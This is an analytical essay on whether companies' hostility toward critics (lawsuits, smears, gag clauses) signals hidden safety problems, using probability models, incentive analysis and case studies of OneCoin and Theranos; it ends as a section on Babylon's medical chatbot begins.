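# How a developer responds to critics as an early sign of hidden safety problems

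## The claim and how to test it

Companies that sell complicated products usually know more about their dangers than anyone outside. Outsiders learn of these dangers largely through critics, meaning anyone who tests or questions a company's safety claims: auditors, journalists, regulators, outside researchers, employees who speak up, and short sellers (investors betting that a share price will fall). Some companies answer their critics, while others sue, threaten, smear or dismiss them, or cut off their access. Many observers treat such hostility as an early sign of a hidden safety problem, meaning a danger in a product or organisation that outsiders cannot yet see, whether or not the company's leaders know of it. Whether this hostility is such a sign is also a question for companies that develop AI, since outsiders can examine little of how those companies build and test their models.

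A short seller quoted in the San Francisco Chronicle in June 1989 said, "The louder they scream, the better the short." The economist Owen Lamont quotes the remark next to Hamlet's line about the lady who protests too much in *Go Down Fighting*, a 2012 study of share returns after companies fought short sellers. The short seller limited the claim to cases "when we have the goods on that company", meaning that the short seller already had evidence of trouble before considering the company's anger. Without that condition, any angry company would be suspect.

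### Three versions of the claim

People who repeat the slogan may mean quite different things by it.

The strict claim is that hostility to critics always comes before failure. A single company that failed while treating its critics decently would refute it. Even if the claim were true, it would be of little use on its own, because sound companies might attack their critics just as often.

The statistical claim is that companies that are hostile to critics are more likely to have a hidden problem. One case cannot prove or refute this, because the claim depends on how often companies with a hidden problem are hostile to critics, compared with companies without one.

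The practical claim is that a developer's hostility to critics is a reason to look harder for hidden problems. Whether this is true depends partly on how strongly hostility is linked to such problems and partly on how much work an inspection takes. If an inspection is easy and the danger is grave, even a weak link can justify it. Even without a link, hostility can be a reason to look harder because many hostile acts remove information. A researcher who loses access to a product can no longer find its faults, so outsiders know less and have to make up the loss another way.

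### A scale of responses

Hostility needs a precise definition before it can be counted. Here, a hostile response is an act that makes criticising the developer more difficult or risky. The scale below runs roughly from the responses that help critics most to those that hurt them most.

| Response | What the company does | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the books | Gives the critic data or access, or pays for an independent check | No |
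| Reasoned denial | Rejects the criticism and publishes evidence that others can examine | No |
| Silence | Declines to comment | No |
| Bare denial | Rejects the criticism and offers no evidence | No |
| Smear | Attacks the critic's honesty, motives or competence | Yes |
| Withdrawal of access | Shuts the critic out of data, premises or products | Yes |
| Legal threat or lawsuit | Makes the critic pay for lawyers and risk damages | Yes |
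| Gag clause or dismissal | Binds an employee to silence, or takes away the employee's job | Yes |

The order of the lower rows is debatable, because a smear can end a career and a lawyer's letter can come to nothing. The important dividing line is between bare denial and smear.

Public relations specialists classify responses differently. O'Dwyer's *An Integrated Strategy Toolkit for Organizational Crisis Communication Strategies (CCS)*, a table that reproduces a 2016 scheme by Cheng, lists legal action, attacking the accuser, plain denial, ignoring the matter and "no comments" under the single heading of denial. This grouping makes sense for an adviser, because the company concedes nothing in any of these responses, but it is poor for someone looking for hidden dangers, because a lawsuit may cost the critic a house while a "no comment" does the critic no harm. Lamont also mixes mild and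 harsh conduct in one category, "belligerent statements", which covers any statement, from a detailed refutation to a threat of legal action, in which the company accuses its critics of improper conduct or false information.

The scale measures how severe a response is, not how loud. Lamont collected his cases from press reports and company announcements, and he warns that they omit private threats of lawsuits. Outside observers have the same problem. They can easily find a furious press release, but a gag clause works only while few people know about it, so a company that looks calm may have dealt with its critics in private.

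### Hostility as a leading indicator

In safety engineering, a leading indicator is something observable that changes before a failure. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as injuries or explosions. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) examined two influential documents on refinery and chemical plant safety and found that neither used the two terms consistently. For example, an alarm that failed a routine test counted as a leading indicator under one definition and a lagging indicator under another.

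Hopkins argues that the frequency of an event matters more than its label. A regulator can track deaths across a whole industry because they are common enough to form a rate. At a single plant, years may pass without a death, so the death rate doesn't show whether safety is improving. Managers there have to count a more frequent precursor to the harm, such as leaks. The collapse of a company or a disaster with its main product is rarer still, so anyone who wants to judge a company beforehand also needs a precursor. The company's treatment of critics is one candidate.

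Hopkins cites research showing that warning signs come before virtually every major accident, but says these signs are often too unusual and ill-defined to serve as indicators. Before the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, staff saw a strange episode of extreme cold in the equipment. They should have investigated it, but nobody could have kept a monthly tally of such episodes. Hostility to critics may be a warning sign of this type. If so, it would support the practical claim, because it would be worth investigating whenever it appeared, but it would be too irregular to support a statistical claim.

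### Odds, false alarms and misses

The statistical claim has an exact form in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its simplest form the rule uses odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before considering how a company treats critics come from the base rate, which is the share of all comparable companies that have a hidden problem. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the signal is among companies with the problem than among those without it.

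Take an invented group of 100 companies, all of which have faced serious criticism. Ten have a hidden safety problem.

| | Hostile response | No hostile response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden problem | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No hidden problem | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Before we know how a company responds to critics, the odds that it has a hidden problem are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Six of the ten companies with a problem attack their critics (60%), as do 18 of the 90 without one (20%), so the likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Multiplying 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 1 to 3, a probability of one in four. The table gives the same result, since 6 of the 24 companies that attack their critics have a problem.

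The 18 sound companies that attacked their critics are false alarms, and the four companies that had a problem but attacked nobody are misses. In this example, hostility raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 25%, but three out of four hostile companies still have no problem. Civility is slightly informative too, as it lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%.

With these numbers, an inspector who chose hostile companies would find a problem in one of every four inspections, compared with one in ten if they chose at random. This supports the practical claim, but an inspector who visited only hostile companies would miss four of the ten problems.

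The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If one company in a hundred has a hidden problem, the same likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to about 3%. If the starting odds are even, it raises the probability to 75%. The short seller of 1989, who already had "the goods", was close to even odds. A newspaper reader who knows only that some company has sued somebody is much closer to one in a hundred. But a likelihood ratio taken from companies in general may not apply to the short seller's case, because companies may react differently to strong evidence than to weak evidence. The ratio should come from comparing guilty and innocent companies that faced accusations of similar weight.

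### Why a list of famous failures cannot settle it

People who argue for the claim tend to point to notorious cases, such as the blood-testing company Theranos, the digital health company Babylon, the aircraft maker Boeing and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. These cases are good evidence of how hostility and concealment can go together. But they cannot be used to estimate a likelihood ratio, because they include only companies that went wrong and so provide data only for the top row of the table above.

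Surfing Complexity's *The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024) illustrates the error, which researchers call selecting on the dependent variable. Drunk drivers are involved in 32% of traffic deaths in the United States, so the other 68% involve sober drivers. These figures don't show that sobriety is dangerous, because they leave out how much of all driving people do sober.

It is easy to make the same mistake with figures on fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases and reports that 84% of the fraudsters displayed at least one behavioural red flag. All of these cases were frauds that an examiner investigated, and there is no comparable figure for honest employees. Many honest people have money troubles or live beyond their means, which are two of the most common flags. Relatively few of the fraudsters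 showed signs of temper. *How to Spot Organizational Fraud, the $3.4 Billion Problem* (Tuttle, 2026) reports irritability, suspiciousness or defensiveness in 11% of them, and ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* also gives 11% for bullying or intimidation. These percentages describe individuals and do not carry over to companies, but they do suggest that a test based on hostility to critics could miss many cases.

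Comparing failures with successes solves only part of the problem, because people describe a company differently once they know how it did. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) gives the example of the computer maker Dell, which Fortune ranked first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later its results had slumped, and commentators accused its management of complacency and hubris, although by Rosenzweig's account the managers had been looking for new business all along. Rosenzweig also describes experiments by the psychologist Barry Staw, who told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, when they had all done about equally well. Members of the groups that were told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change. A former employee of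 a failed company who recalls that "management never tolerated questions" may be right, but knowing that the company failed may have shaped the memory.

A related experiment, published by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, found that people who know an outcome overestimate how well they could have foreseen it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Investors do complain of hindsight bias. Aaron Harris, writing in The Information about Theranos and FTX, argued that most such blunders are "only obvious in hindsight".

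Rosenzweig recommends using data gathered independently of the outcome. The claim about critics is better suited to this than most theories of corporate culture, because lawsuits and dismissals leave records, whereas "arrogance" is an impression. But how thoroughly people search for those records still depends on the outcome. When a company collapses, prosecutors, bankruptcy lawyers and reporters go through its correspondence and find the threats it made in private. Outsiders rarely read the correspondence of a company that is doing well. Hostile acts therefore come to light more often at failed companies than at sound ones, which makes the signal look stronger than it is.

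Some errors run in the opposite direction. If a company frightens its critics into silence and the danger never surfaces, an observer will wrongly record a false alarm. A company that nobody criticised won't appear on a list of companies that fought their critics, whether it is sound or has a danger that no one has looked for. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues more generally that the organisations open to observation are a biased sample of those that ever existed, and that people who learn from them form false beliefs about what works.

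### Three questions for every case

A case history can still contribute something if the reader puts the same questions to each one.

A hostile act can be an early sign only if it came before the problem was publicly known. A company that sues a newspaper after regulators have announced their findings is reacting to a failure, so its lawsuit gives no advance warning. Checking this requires the date of the act and the date of the first solid public evidence. The gap between them is the time that a watchful outsider would have gained.

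A test of the claim should check whether the problem was one of safety, because evidence about one kind of trouble may not transfer to another. The short seller of 1989 was talking about share prices, and a company can be badly overpriced or falsify its accounts without endangering anyone. A good measure of one safety risk can also miss another. Hopkins notes that the Longford plant had an impeccable record on lost-time injuries but managed its major hazards poorly.

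Would a sound company have acted the same way? This is the hardest of the three questions to answer, and the likelihood ratio depends on it. Benoit (1997) lists attacking the accuser among the standard ways of repairing an image, alongside compensation and corrective action. Critics can also be wrong, or paid to exaggerate. Reynolds, Carlton and colleagues (2025), in *Paul Hastings partners*, describe short sellers' reports as "often sensational in tone and light on substance". They are lawyers who advise the companies under attack, so they have an interest in saying so, but a company that faces a false report does have good reason to hit back. Lamont observes that most firms do not attack short sellers, but most firms also attract very little short selling and have nobody to attack, so the rarity of attacks is weak evidence that an attack signals a problem. The answer will often depend on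 the particular act. An innocent company might well sue over a forged document, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for forbidding engineers to speak to a safety regulator.

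## Why a company with something to hide attacks its critics, and why others do too

Whether a safe company would attack its critics as readily as a dangerous one depends on what each would gain. A simple mathematical model makes this comparison exact.

### What an attack costs and what it buys

Suppose that a critic has made a serious accusation. The company can leave the critic alone or attack. An attack costs C, which covers lawyers' fees, managers' time and any bad publicity. In return it lowers the probability that the criticism does damage by an amount d, because the critic may retract, run out of money or lose the public's trust. A company with a real defect loses L if the criticism succeeds. A sound company facing a false accusation loses F if people believe it. Each attacks when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

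defective company attacks if d × L > C

sound company attacks if d × F > C

L will usually be larger than F, because a defective company faces recalls, compensation and perhaps prosecution, while a sound one can hope to clear its name. If d is 0.3, L is 100 and F is 20, in any unit of money, an attack is worth 30 to the defective company and 6 to the sound one.

| Cost of an attack (C) | Defective company | Sound company | What an attack tells an observer |
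|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Attacks | Attacks | Nothing |
| 10 | Attacks | Does not attack | The company has a defect |
| 40 | Does not attack | Does not attack | There is no attack to observe |

With these numbers, hostility is informative only if a developer loses between 6 and 30 by attacking a critic. If the loss is smaller, attacking is worthwhile for every developer, and if it is larger, attacking is worthwhile for none.

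The cost of attacking a critic differs from company to company. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40, 75% of defective companies attack (30 out of 40) and 15% of sound ones do (6 out of 40). The likelihood ratio is 5, which is L divided by F. If costs are low everywhere, spread evenly between 0 and 12, all the defective companies attack and so do half of the sound ones, and the ratio drops to 2. Hostility is therefore a poor signal in an industry where legal threats are common.

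The value of d depends on the critic. A threat that silences a former employee may have little effect on a newspaper with its own lawyers. If d is 0.3 for the employee and 0.05 for the newspaper, a defective company with an attack cost of 10 will attack the employee but not the newspaper. Someone who watched only the company's dealings with the press would miss the attack.

An attack can also backfire, which makes d negative. Brendel and Ryans (2021) point out in *Responding to activist short sellers* that answering a short seller may persuade investors that the short seller matters. If the company's share price has not fallen, its managers have little to regain by responding.

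### Suing as a bluff

A company can sue over criticism it knows is true. Brendel and Ryans describe this as a bluff, which can work because a short seller who cannot afford a defence may have to settle and retract the report. The suit may also deter regulators and other short sellers by showing them that the company would be expensive to pursue.

A company that believes an accusation is false has less to fear from a lawsuit than one that is bluffing, because each side must hand over relevant documents during disclosure (called discovery in the US). Brendel and Ryans therefore argue that a lawsuit can be a credible sign of innocence.

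The signal can reverse once the model includes the probability, r, that a lawsuit exposes the defect. Suing then reduces the defective company's danger by only d − r. If r is 0.27, suing is worth 0.03 × 100, or 3, to that company. If a lawsuit costs 5, the defective company doesn't sue, but the sound company, which still gains 6, does.

A company that is bluffing can avoid this risk by threatening a suit and never filing it, or by dropping the case before any documents change hands. The threat alone may frighten the critic almost as much as a real suit would. So it matters how far a company takes its case. Any company can threaten to sue, but one with incriminating files has good reason to stop before disclosure, unless its leaders don't know what is in the files or are prepared to hide them.

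The law also affects how risky it is for a company to bluff. In the United States, according to Brendel and Ryans, the company has to prove the critic's statement was false. English law presumes that a defamatory statement is false unless the critic proves it true, which makes the threat of a suit more frightening.

On 26 April 2017 the London libel firm Carter-Ruck wrote to Jennifer McAdam on behalf of OneCoin, a fraudulent cryptocurrency scheme that took about $4 billion from investors, threatening to sue her for defamation. McAdam had lost her inheritance in the scheme and was warning other investors about it. The case involved financial fraud rather than a safety problem, but the incentives are similar. OneCoin's files show how the threat came about.

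Campaigners later obtained the firm's internal papers and described them in Tax Policy Associates' *Carter-Ruck enabled the $4bn OneCoin fraud. Was it a crime?* (2025). OneCoin had blocked withdrawals on 1 January 2017, and an anxious promoter was asking for a public statement to calm her customers. The Carter-Ruck partner on the case wrote that legal action would "reassure members" and send "a strong PR message". The same partner set out the risk of a trial in a handwritten note. McAdam's side would bring up the blockchain, the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency runs. After the possibility that OneCoin had none, the partner wrote "scam", "fraud" and "criminal".

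OneCoin never sued. According to the regulator of English solicitors, OneCoin's evidence about the blockchain proved inadequate on 9 May. Two days later the partner, who had by then taken a barrister's opinion, advised against a claim. Her barristers set out these dates in the *Respondent's Skeleton Argument* (2025), which they filed when the regulator accused her of making an improper threat. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal dismissed the charge in its *Tribunal's Memorandum* (2025), finding that she had acted on her client's instructions, had no reason at that stage to disbelieve them and had given conscientious advice. The regulator withdrew its appeal in July 2026, as her barristers' chambers, 5RB, reported in *SRA Withdraws Appeal Against Carter-Ruck Partner and Agrees to Pay Costs* (2026).

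The Law Gazette reported that the tribunal had earlier concluded that OneCoin hired the firm to further a fraud. It also carried the firm's reply that it had acted in good faith and known nothing of the fraud. But an honest business with a grievance could have sent the same letter to McAdam. The tribunal called the letter moderate in tone and "entirely consistent" with the standard letters that lawyers send before a defamation claim.

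### Other reasons for hostility

Managers often don't know whether their company has a defect, though the model assumes they do. Brendel and Ryans model managers as having only an imperfect signal of what their company is worth, and note that a fall in the share price may make managers less sure of it.

Leaders who sincerely believe in a flawed product think the accusation is false. They weigh F instead of L, so they attack no more often than the leaders of a sound company. If costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the leaders of half of the defective companies are sincere, the share of defective companies that attack falls from 75% to 45%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 3.

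Sincerely believing that the product is safe can also make leaders more aggressive. If they regard the criticism as slander and expect their own documents to vindicate them, the risk of disclosure won't deter them. They may therefore take a case to trial that leaders knowingly hiding a problem would have dropped, even though the product is equally dangerous in both cases.

Critics are sometimes wrong, and some profit from being believed. Short sellers generally benefit from a reputation for accuracy, but Brendel and Ryans cite theoretical work in which short sellers' most profitable strategy includes some false reports. They also cite a study of anonymous online posts whose writers distorted the facts to profit from a temporary fall in the share price. A false report can ruin a company that depends on confidence, such as a bank or a business about to raise money. If F is 60 instead of 20,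 an attack is worth 18 to the sound company, so it will attack if doing so costs 10.

Strict defamation law can increase F as well. Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, use "warming effect" to describe how statements become more credible when a speaker can be liable for false ones. Arbel and Mungan (2019) add that the extra trust can harm the people discussed. So a law that makes it easier to sue makes it easier for a sound company to attack critics, and also raises the damage from a false accusation that someone publishes anyway. Both effects make hostility more common among sound companies and so less informative.

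Protecting trade secrets is an innocent reason for a company to shut people out. A manufacturer may forbid its engineers to discuss a process, or refuse to let an outside researcher examine it, because a competitor would pay for the details. But suing a critic might force the company to disclose those secrets in court. Trade secrets therefore plausibly explain withdrawing access, or a gag clause that still lets staff talk to regulators, but they are a weak explanation for a lawsuit.

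Legal advice can lead a company to fight its critics. According to the skeleton argument in the OneCoin case, people may infer that a defamatory statement is true if nobody challenges it, and companies nearly always have public relations in mind when they sue for libel. Under the same argument, a solicitor in England may put forward a client's account without investigating it, even while doubting it, and has no duty to protect the other side from a hopeless claim. The tribunal accepted most of this reasoning but said that a solicitor must not advance a case that they know to be false. A letter from a famous firm is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked the facts. Lawyers may also advise silence, because a company can be liable for a public statement that turns out to be wrong.

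Some hostility comes from temperament. A founder who insults restaurant reviewers and rival executives will probably insult a safety researcher too, so the insult is weak evidence about the product. It would be stronger evidence coming from a company that normally answers its critics politely. The useful comparison is with the company's past behaviour and with how it treats critics on matters unrelated to safety.

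### Why a company with a defect may prefer charm

A company can also protect a secret by charming its critic, for example by inviting the critic to visit, supplying a friendly expert or promising a review. Suppose that charm costs 3 and reduces the probability of damage by 0.25. It saves the defective company 25, for a net gain of 22. An attack costs 10 and saves 30, for a net gain of only 20, so the company chooses charm. The sound company also chooses charm, because it gains 2 that way and would lose 4 by attacking. Both companies now behave the same way, so an observer who waits for hostility misses the defect.

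Charm probably works less well on a critic who already has documents or test results. If it reduces the probability of damage by only 0.05, it leaves the defective company 2 better off, and attacking is much better. On this reasoning, a company with a secret would be pleasant at first and turn hostile once a critic had solid evidence. Its hostility would then be a fairly reliable warning but would come late.

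A company can also say nothing. Investors only partly believe a short seller, so a company that knows the report is accurate loses less by staying silent than by confessing. In Brendel and Ryans's sample of 351 reports, no company simply admitted the allegations were true. They know of one exception outside the sample, the head of the Spanish wifi company Gowex, who confessed immediately after a short seller's report in 2014.

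An internal investigation looks more cooperative than silence but may reveal no more. If a company hires outside lawyers to conduct it, attorney–client privilege allows the company to keep the findings confidential. Brendel and Ryans expected directors to take this expensive step mainly when they suspected fraud or could not rule it out, and companies that investigated had worse outcomes than others.

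A civil answer can reassure investors even when some of a critic's concerns are justified, as General Electric's did in 2019. The analyst Harry Markopolos accused the company of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11% in a day. The company published a rebuttal and the price recovered. The American securities regulator investigated anyway and found violations related to issues Markopolos had raised, and in December 2020 the company agreed to pay $200 million.

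### How hostility can create the danger

Hostility can also come before the defect, when managers who punish bad news stop hearing about small faults, which then grow.

If ten employees notice the same fault and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one speaks up is 89%. If the company then dismisses someone who raised a different concern, and each person's chance of reporting the fault falls to 2%, the chance that anyone reports it drops to 18%. Punishing one person has deprived the company of most of its warnings, an example of a chilling effect. Its managers receive fewer reports and may conclude that the product is getting safer.

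The sociologist Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine, built a typology of organisational cultures around this flow of information. He argued in 2004 that staff learn what to pass on by watching what their leaders reward and punish. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from a research programme on software teams, reproduces his scheme. The rows that matter most here are these:

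| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' main concern | Personal power | Rules and departmental territory | The mission |
| Bearer of bad news | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Response to failure | Find a scapegoat | Apply the rules of justice | Find the cause |
| Response to new ideas | Crush them | Treat them as a problem | Try them |

In a pathological organisation, people who know about a fault protect themselves by keeping quiet. In a bureaucratic one they can report it, but the report may sit in the wrong department with nobody acting on it. A generative organisation teaches people to report bad news and uses it to look for the cause. Westrum also ranked how organisations can respond to a sign of trouble, from suppressing it, to repairing the one fault, to searching for the same fault elsewhere and asking how it arose. He regarded suppression as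 the mark of the pathological type.

In an organisation of the bureaucratic type, warnings can get lost without much malice. In the early 1980s, some people suspected that HIV and hepatitis had contaminated Canada's blood supply. According to Westrum's summary of the official Krever inquiry, the authorities muted doubts, muzzled critics and misled the public. They kept distributing suspect products after safer, heat-treated ones became available, and more than a thousand people died. Some of this was hostile, but Westrum mainly blamed the institutions' bureaucratic habits. A search for hostile acts would have missed an organisation whose managers merely ignored the warnings.

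Evidence for the typology is weaker than its popularity suggests. DORA reports that a generative culture predicts better performance by software teams, but it measures culture by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as that nobody is punished for bringing bad news. People who know their team is doing well may describe it too favorably, as people did in Staw's experiments on groups. Delivering software well is also different from preventing accidents. Westrum acknowledged that his typology had more support from case studies than from systematic tests. Studies of hospitals and nuclear plants are more directly relevant.

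If hostility creates the danger, the leaders may be sincere, because nobody dares to tell them about the fault. Such a company would probably have treated its staff harshly for years, over many subjects, before any serious defect existed. A company that is hiding something would likely attack only the people closest to the secret, and only after its managers learn of the problem. When the attacks began and whom they targeted can therefore help distinguish the two cases.

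### Pressure as a common cause

Hostility and defects can also share a cause. A company that is running out of money, or has promised a product by a certain date, may skip tests to save time. Its managers will also have little patience with an engineer who asks for another month.

Pressure makes hostility more likely at sound companies as well. An accusation does more harm a week before a company must raise money than in a quiet year. If this doubles F from 20 to 40, the sound company gains 12 by attacking, which is more than the 10 it loses by attacking, so it will attack. A fair test would compare companies under similar pressure. Otherwise hostility may only indicate that a company is under pressure, which an observer could often learn more easily from its accounts or its launch date.

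### What would happen under a ban on retaliation

Suppose that a law banned retaliation against critics and worked perfectly. The explanations predict different results.

| Why hostility and defects go together | Faults that come to light | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| The company is hiding a defect | More at first | Fewer later, if hiding faults no longer pays |
| Hostility silences warnings | More small ones at first, then fewer serious ones | Fewer grow serious, because staff report them early |
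| Pressure causes both | Somewhat more, as critics speak freely | About the same, because the pressure remains |
| No real link (bad temper, mistaken critics) | About the same, with more false accusations | About the same |

The number of serious failures some years after the ban would be more revealing than the number of faults reported soon after it. Most of the explanations predict an early rise in reports, which could even be mistaken for a sign that the ban had made products more dangerous. If serious failures later fell, hostility had probably been helping to hide or create dangers. If they stayed the same, pressure would be a better explanation, and regulators would do more good by dealing with deadlines or finances.

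A complete ban would also remove the signal, because observers would have no attacks to see. An imperfect ban could strengthen it. Suppose the expected penalty raises the downside of an attack for the company from 5 to 25. Sound companies would stop, because they gain only 6 by attacking. Defective companies gain 30 and would continue, so any company that still retaliated would have a great deal to lose.

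Europe is trying a partial version of such a ban. SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation, is campaigners' term for an abusive suit meant to silence a critic. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe had documented 1,303 such suits, including 167 from 2024, according to the Association of European Journalists' *2025 Report* (2025). An EU law against them came into force in May 2024, and member states had until May 2026 to write it into national law. If some countries applied it earlier than others, researchers could compare the results. They would need to count accidents and exposed defects as well as lawsuits, because a fall in lawsuits alone would not show that anyone was safer. They would also need to look for threats that never reached court, such as the letter OneCoin's lawyers sent to McAdam, because those leave no case for a judge to dismiss.

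## Open attacks on critics: Theranos and Babylon

A threat that never reaches court can stay private for years. Theranos, an American blood-testing company, threatened several former employees in 2015, and the public learned how it had treated them only after inspectors had condemned its laboratory. Babylon, a British digital health company, attacked a critic publicly in a press release. Patients relied on both companies' products for medical decisions, so a hidden fault could have injured them.

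### Theranos and the doubters in its laboratory

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised a small machine that would run any standard blood test on a few drops from a fingertip. In September 2013 the company began testing patients at Walgreens pharmacies. It had not yet validated any test for patients on its own device, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), filed in Holmes's appeal against her fraud conviction. The device never ran more than 12 types of test. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines and hid this from Walgreens and investors.

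Erika Cheung, a recent graduate, began testing patients' samples on Theranos's Edison device in October 2013. At Holmes's trial, she testified that the Edison failed half the time on some tests, such as those for thyroid markers and testosterone. According to Courthouse News, she said that she took the problem to Theranos's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, in April 2014, and that he seemed irritated and told her to process samples and let more qualified people worry about the testing. Managers at sound companies say such things too, so an observer could infer little from the rebuke alone.

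Tyler Shultz, another young employee, was the grandson of George Shultz, a former US secretary of state on the Theranos board. He first complained to Holmes that the company discarded inconvenient results when it checked its tests. She sent him to a vice-president, who told him that later tests had cleared up the ambiguous ones, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. On 11 April 2014 Shultz emailed Holmes to say that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani, who belittled Shultz's grasp of basic mathematics and laboratory science, according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Balwani added that he had replied only because of who Shultz's grandfather was. Shultz resigned the same day.

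Balwani's email is the first hostile act at Theranos with a clear date and a written record. It was a mild smear that only a few people saw.

Shultz complained to New York state regulators under an alias, and Cheung also complained to regulators. Shultz also went to his grandfather, who told him he was wrong. Tyler Shultz recalled in NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022) that Holmes had assured his grandfather that Theranos went beyond every regulatory standard. In November 2014 the laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, also resigned because he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust.

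John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who later exposed Theranos, said that employees who raised questions were fired or marginalised, or left. Relihan's *4 red flags that signaled Theranos' downfall* describes a 2018 talk in which he said that "airtight" non-disclosure agreements and lawsuits against former employees had kept many from going to regulators, the press or the board. Theranos had already failed by then, so hindsight may have coloured what his sources told him about its culture. The emails and text messages that prosecutors used are better evidence because the people involved wrote them at the time.

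### Threats to the Journal's sources

In spring 2015 Holmes and Balwani learned that Carreyrou was investigating Theranos. Prosecutors said the pair reacted by trying to make sure he would get a fingertip test, the company's showpiece, if he came in for a blood test, and by trying to find out who was talking to him. By May Balwani had named "Tyler", "Erika" and "Adam" in a text message, and Holmes replied, "I know."

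Theranos then threatened critics with lawsuits. It accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his non-disclosure agreement, sent lawyers to press him to identify other whistleblowers, and hired private investigators to follow him. He said he and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported from the trial that after Cheung had started a new job, a man waited in a car all day to hand her a letter from David Boies, one of America's best-known litigators. Boies's firm also threatened to sue Rochelle Gibbons, the widow of a Theranos scientist, for talking to a reporter. Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower* (2016) reproduces part of that letter and notes that Boies was a Theranos director as well as its lawyer.

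Holmes also tried to stop the Journal from publishing. The article appeared on 15 October 2015 and revealed how little the device could do and how much of the testing Theranos did on other companies' machines. Holmes told a staff meeting that the Journal was wrong, and employees chanted an obscenity at Carreyrou. On television she said that Theranos's own device could run every test the laboratory offered, although the company had stopped using the device by July.

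### What the inspectors found

Federal inspectors visited Theranos unannounced in August and September 2015, before the article appeared. They came from the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees blood laboratories. CMS described its visit as partly a "complaint survey", so the threats had not kept complaints from reaching the agency.

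On 25 January 2016 CMS notified Theranos that its laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) quotes the official definition, which covers violations that have caused, are causing or are likely to cause serious injury or death. Theranos replied on 12 February. CMS rejected the reply as not credible in *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter dated 18 March. Theranos had cited exhibits that CMS could not find in the submission, and had repeatedly said, without showing why, that it expected no effect on patients.

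That letter shows that Cheung and Shultz were right about the Edison. CMS had cited Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for a version of the device before 15 May 2014, which covers the months when the two employees were objecting to its quality control. Inspectors also found faults beyond the Edison. In one outside check of the laboratory's accuracy in 2014, four of its five results for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart damage, fell outside the acceptable range. Theranos ran those tests on a Siemens machine.

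Holmes hired Kingshuk Das as laboratory director in December 2015. He told her that the Edison was reporting prostate results for women, and he concluded that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use". In March 2016 Theranos voided all of the 50,000 to 60,000 results the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. The company closed the laboratory later that year and dissolved in 2018.

This was clearly a safety problem as well as a fraud on investors. Theranos told one woman with a healthy pregnancy that she was miscarrying, gave a man results indicating late-stage prostate cancer that he did not have, and wrongly told another patient that she had HIV. The number of patients harmed is much less certain. Das's review did not establish how many of the voided results were wrong, and neither did the trial. According to the Idaho State Bar's *Elizabeth Holmes Theranos Founder CEO and Convicted Felon*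 (2022), patients could testify that their results were incorrect but not about how the errors had affected them.

The jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts of defrauding patients. A second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. A federal appeals court upheld both sets of convictions in February 2025 in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025). Holmes's acquittal on the patient counts does not mean that patients' test results were accurate.

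### Would a sound company have made the same threats?

According to Dark Daily, Holmes testified that Theranos threatened Cheung only to protect its trade secrets, but acknowledged that Cheung's concerns had proved correct. A company with a working machine might have sent the same letter, so an outsider could not have told from the letter alone whether the Edison worked.

Other acts are harder to explain as protecting trade secrets. Balwani mocked Shultz in April 2014 after Shultz had taken his worries to the chief executive, which is what a company protecting its secrets should want. Pressing Shultz to name other whistleblowers would do more to silence them than to keep a competitor from copying the Edison.

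The private messages weaken the explanation further. In late 2014 Holmes and Balwani texted each other that the laboratory was a "disaster zone". In 2015, while they were trying to stop the Journal's article, Balwani complained to Holmes that the company lacked "solid substance" and suggested admitting that it had a large conventional laboratory, because "[t]his will shock people". Both leaders knew at least that the laboratory was in serious trouble, although Holmes's defence was that she believed in the device even after others had told her it did not work. A lawsuit would have let Shultz's lawyers ask for the laboratory's quality-control records, so bluffing about a lawsuit was safer for Theranos than filing one.

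### Babylon's chatbot and the doctor who tested it

Babylon's symptom checker was a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, listed possible causes and advised them what to do, such as book a doctor's appointment or go to hospital. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* explains that it relied mainly on a large map linking diseases to symptoms. Regulators classed it, like a walking stick, as a low-risk medical device.

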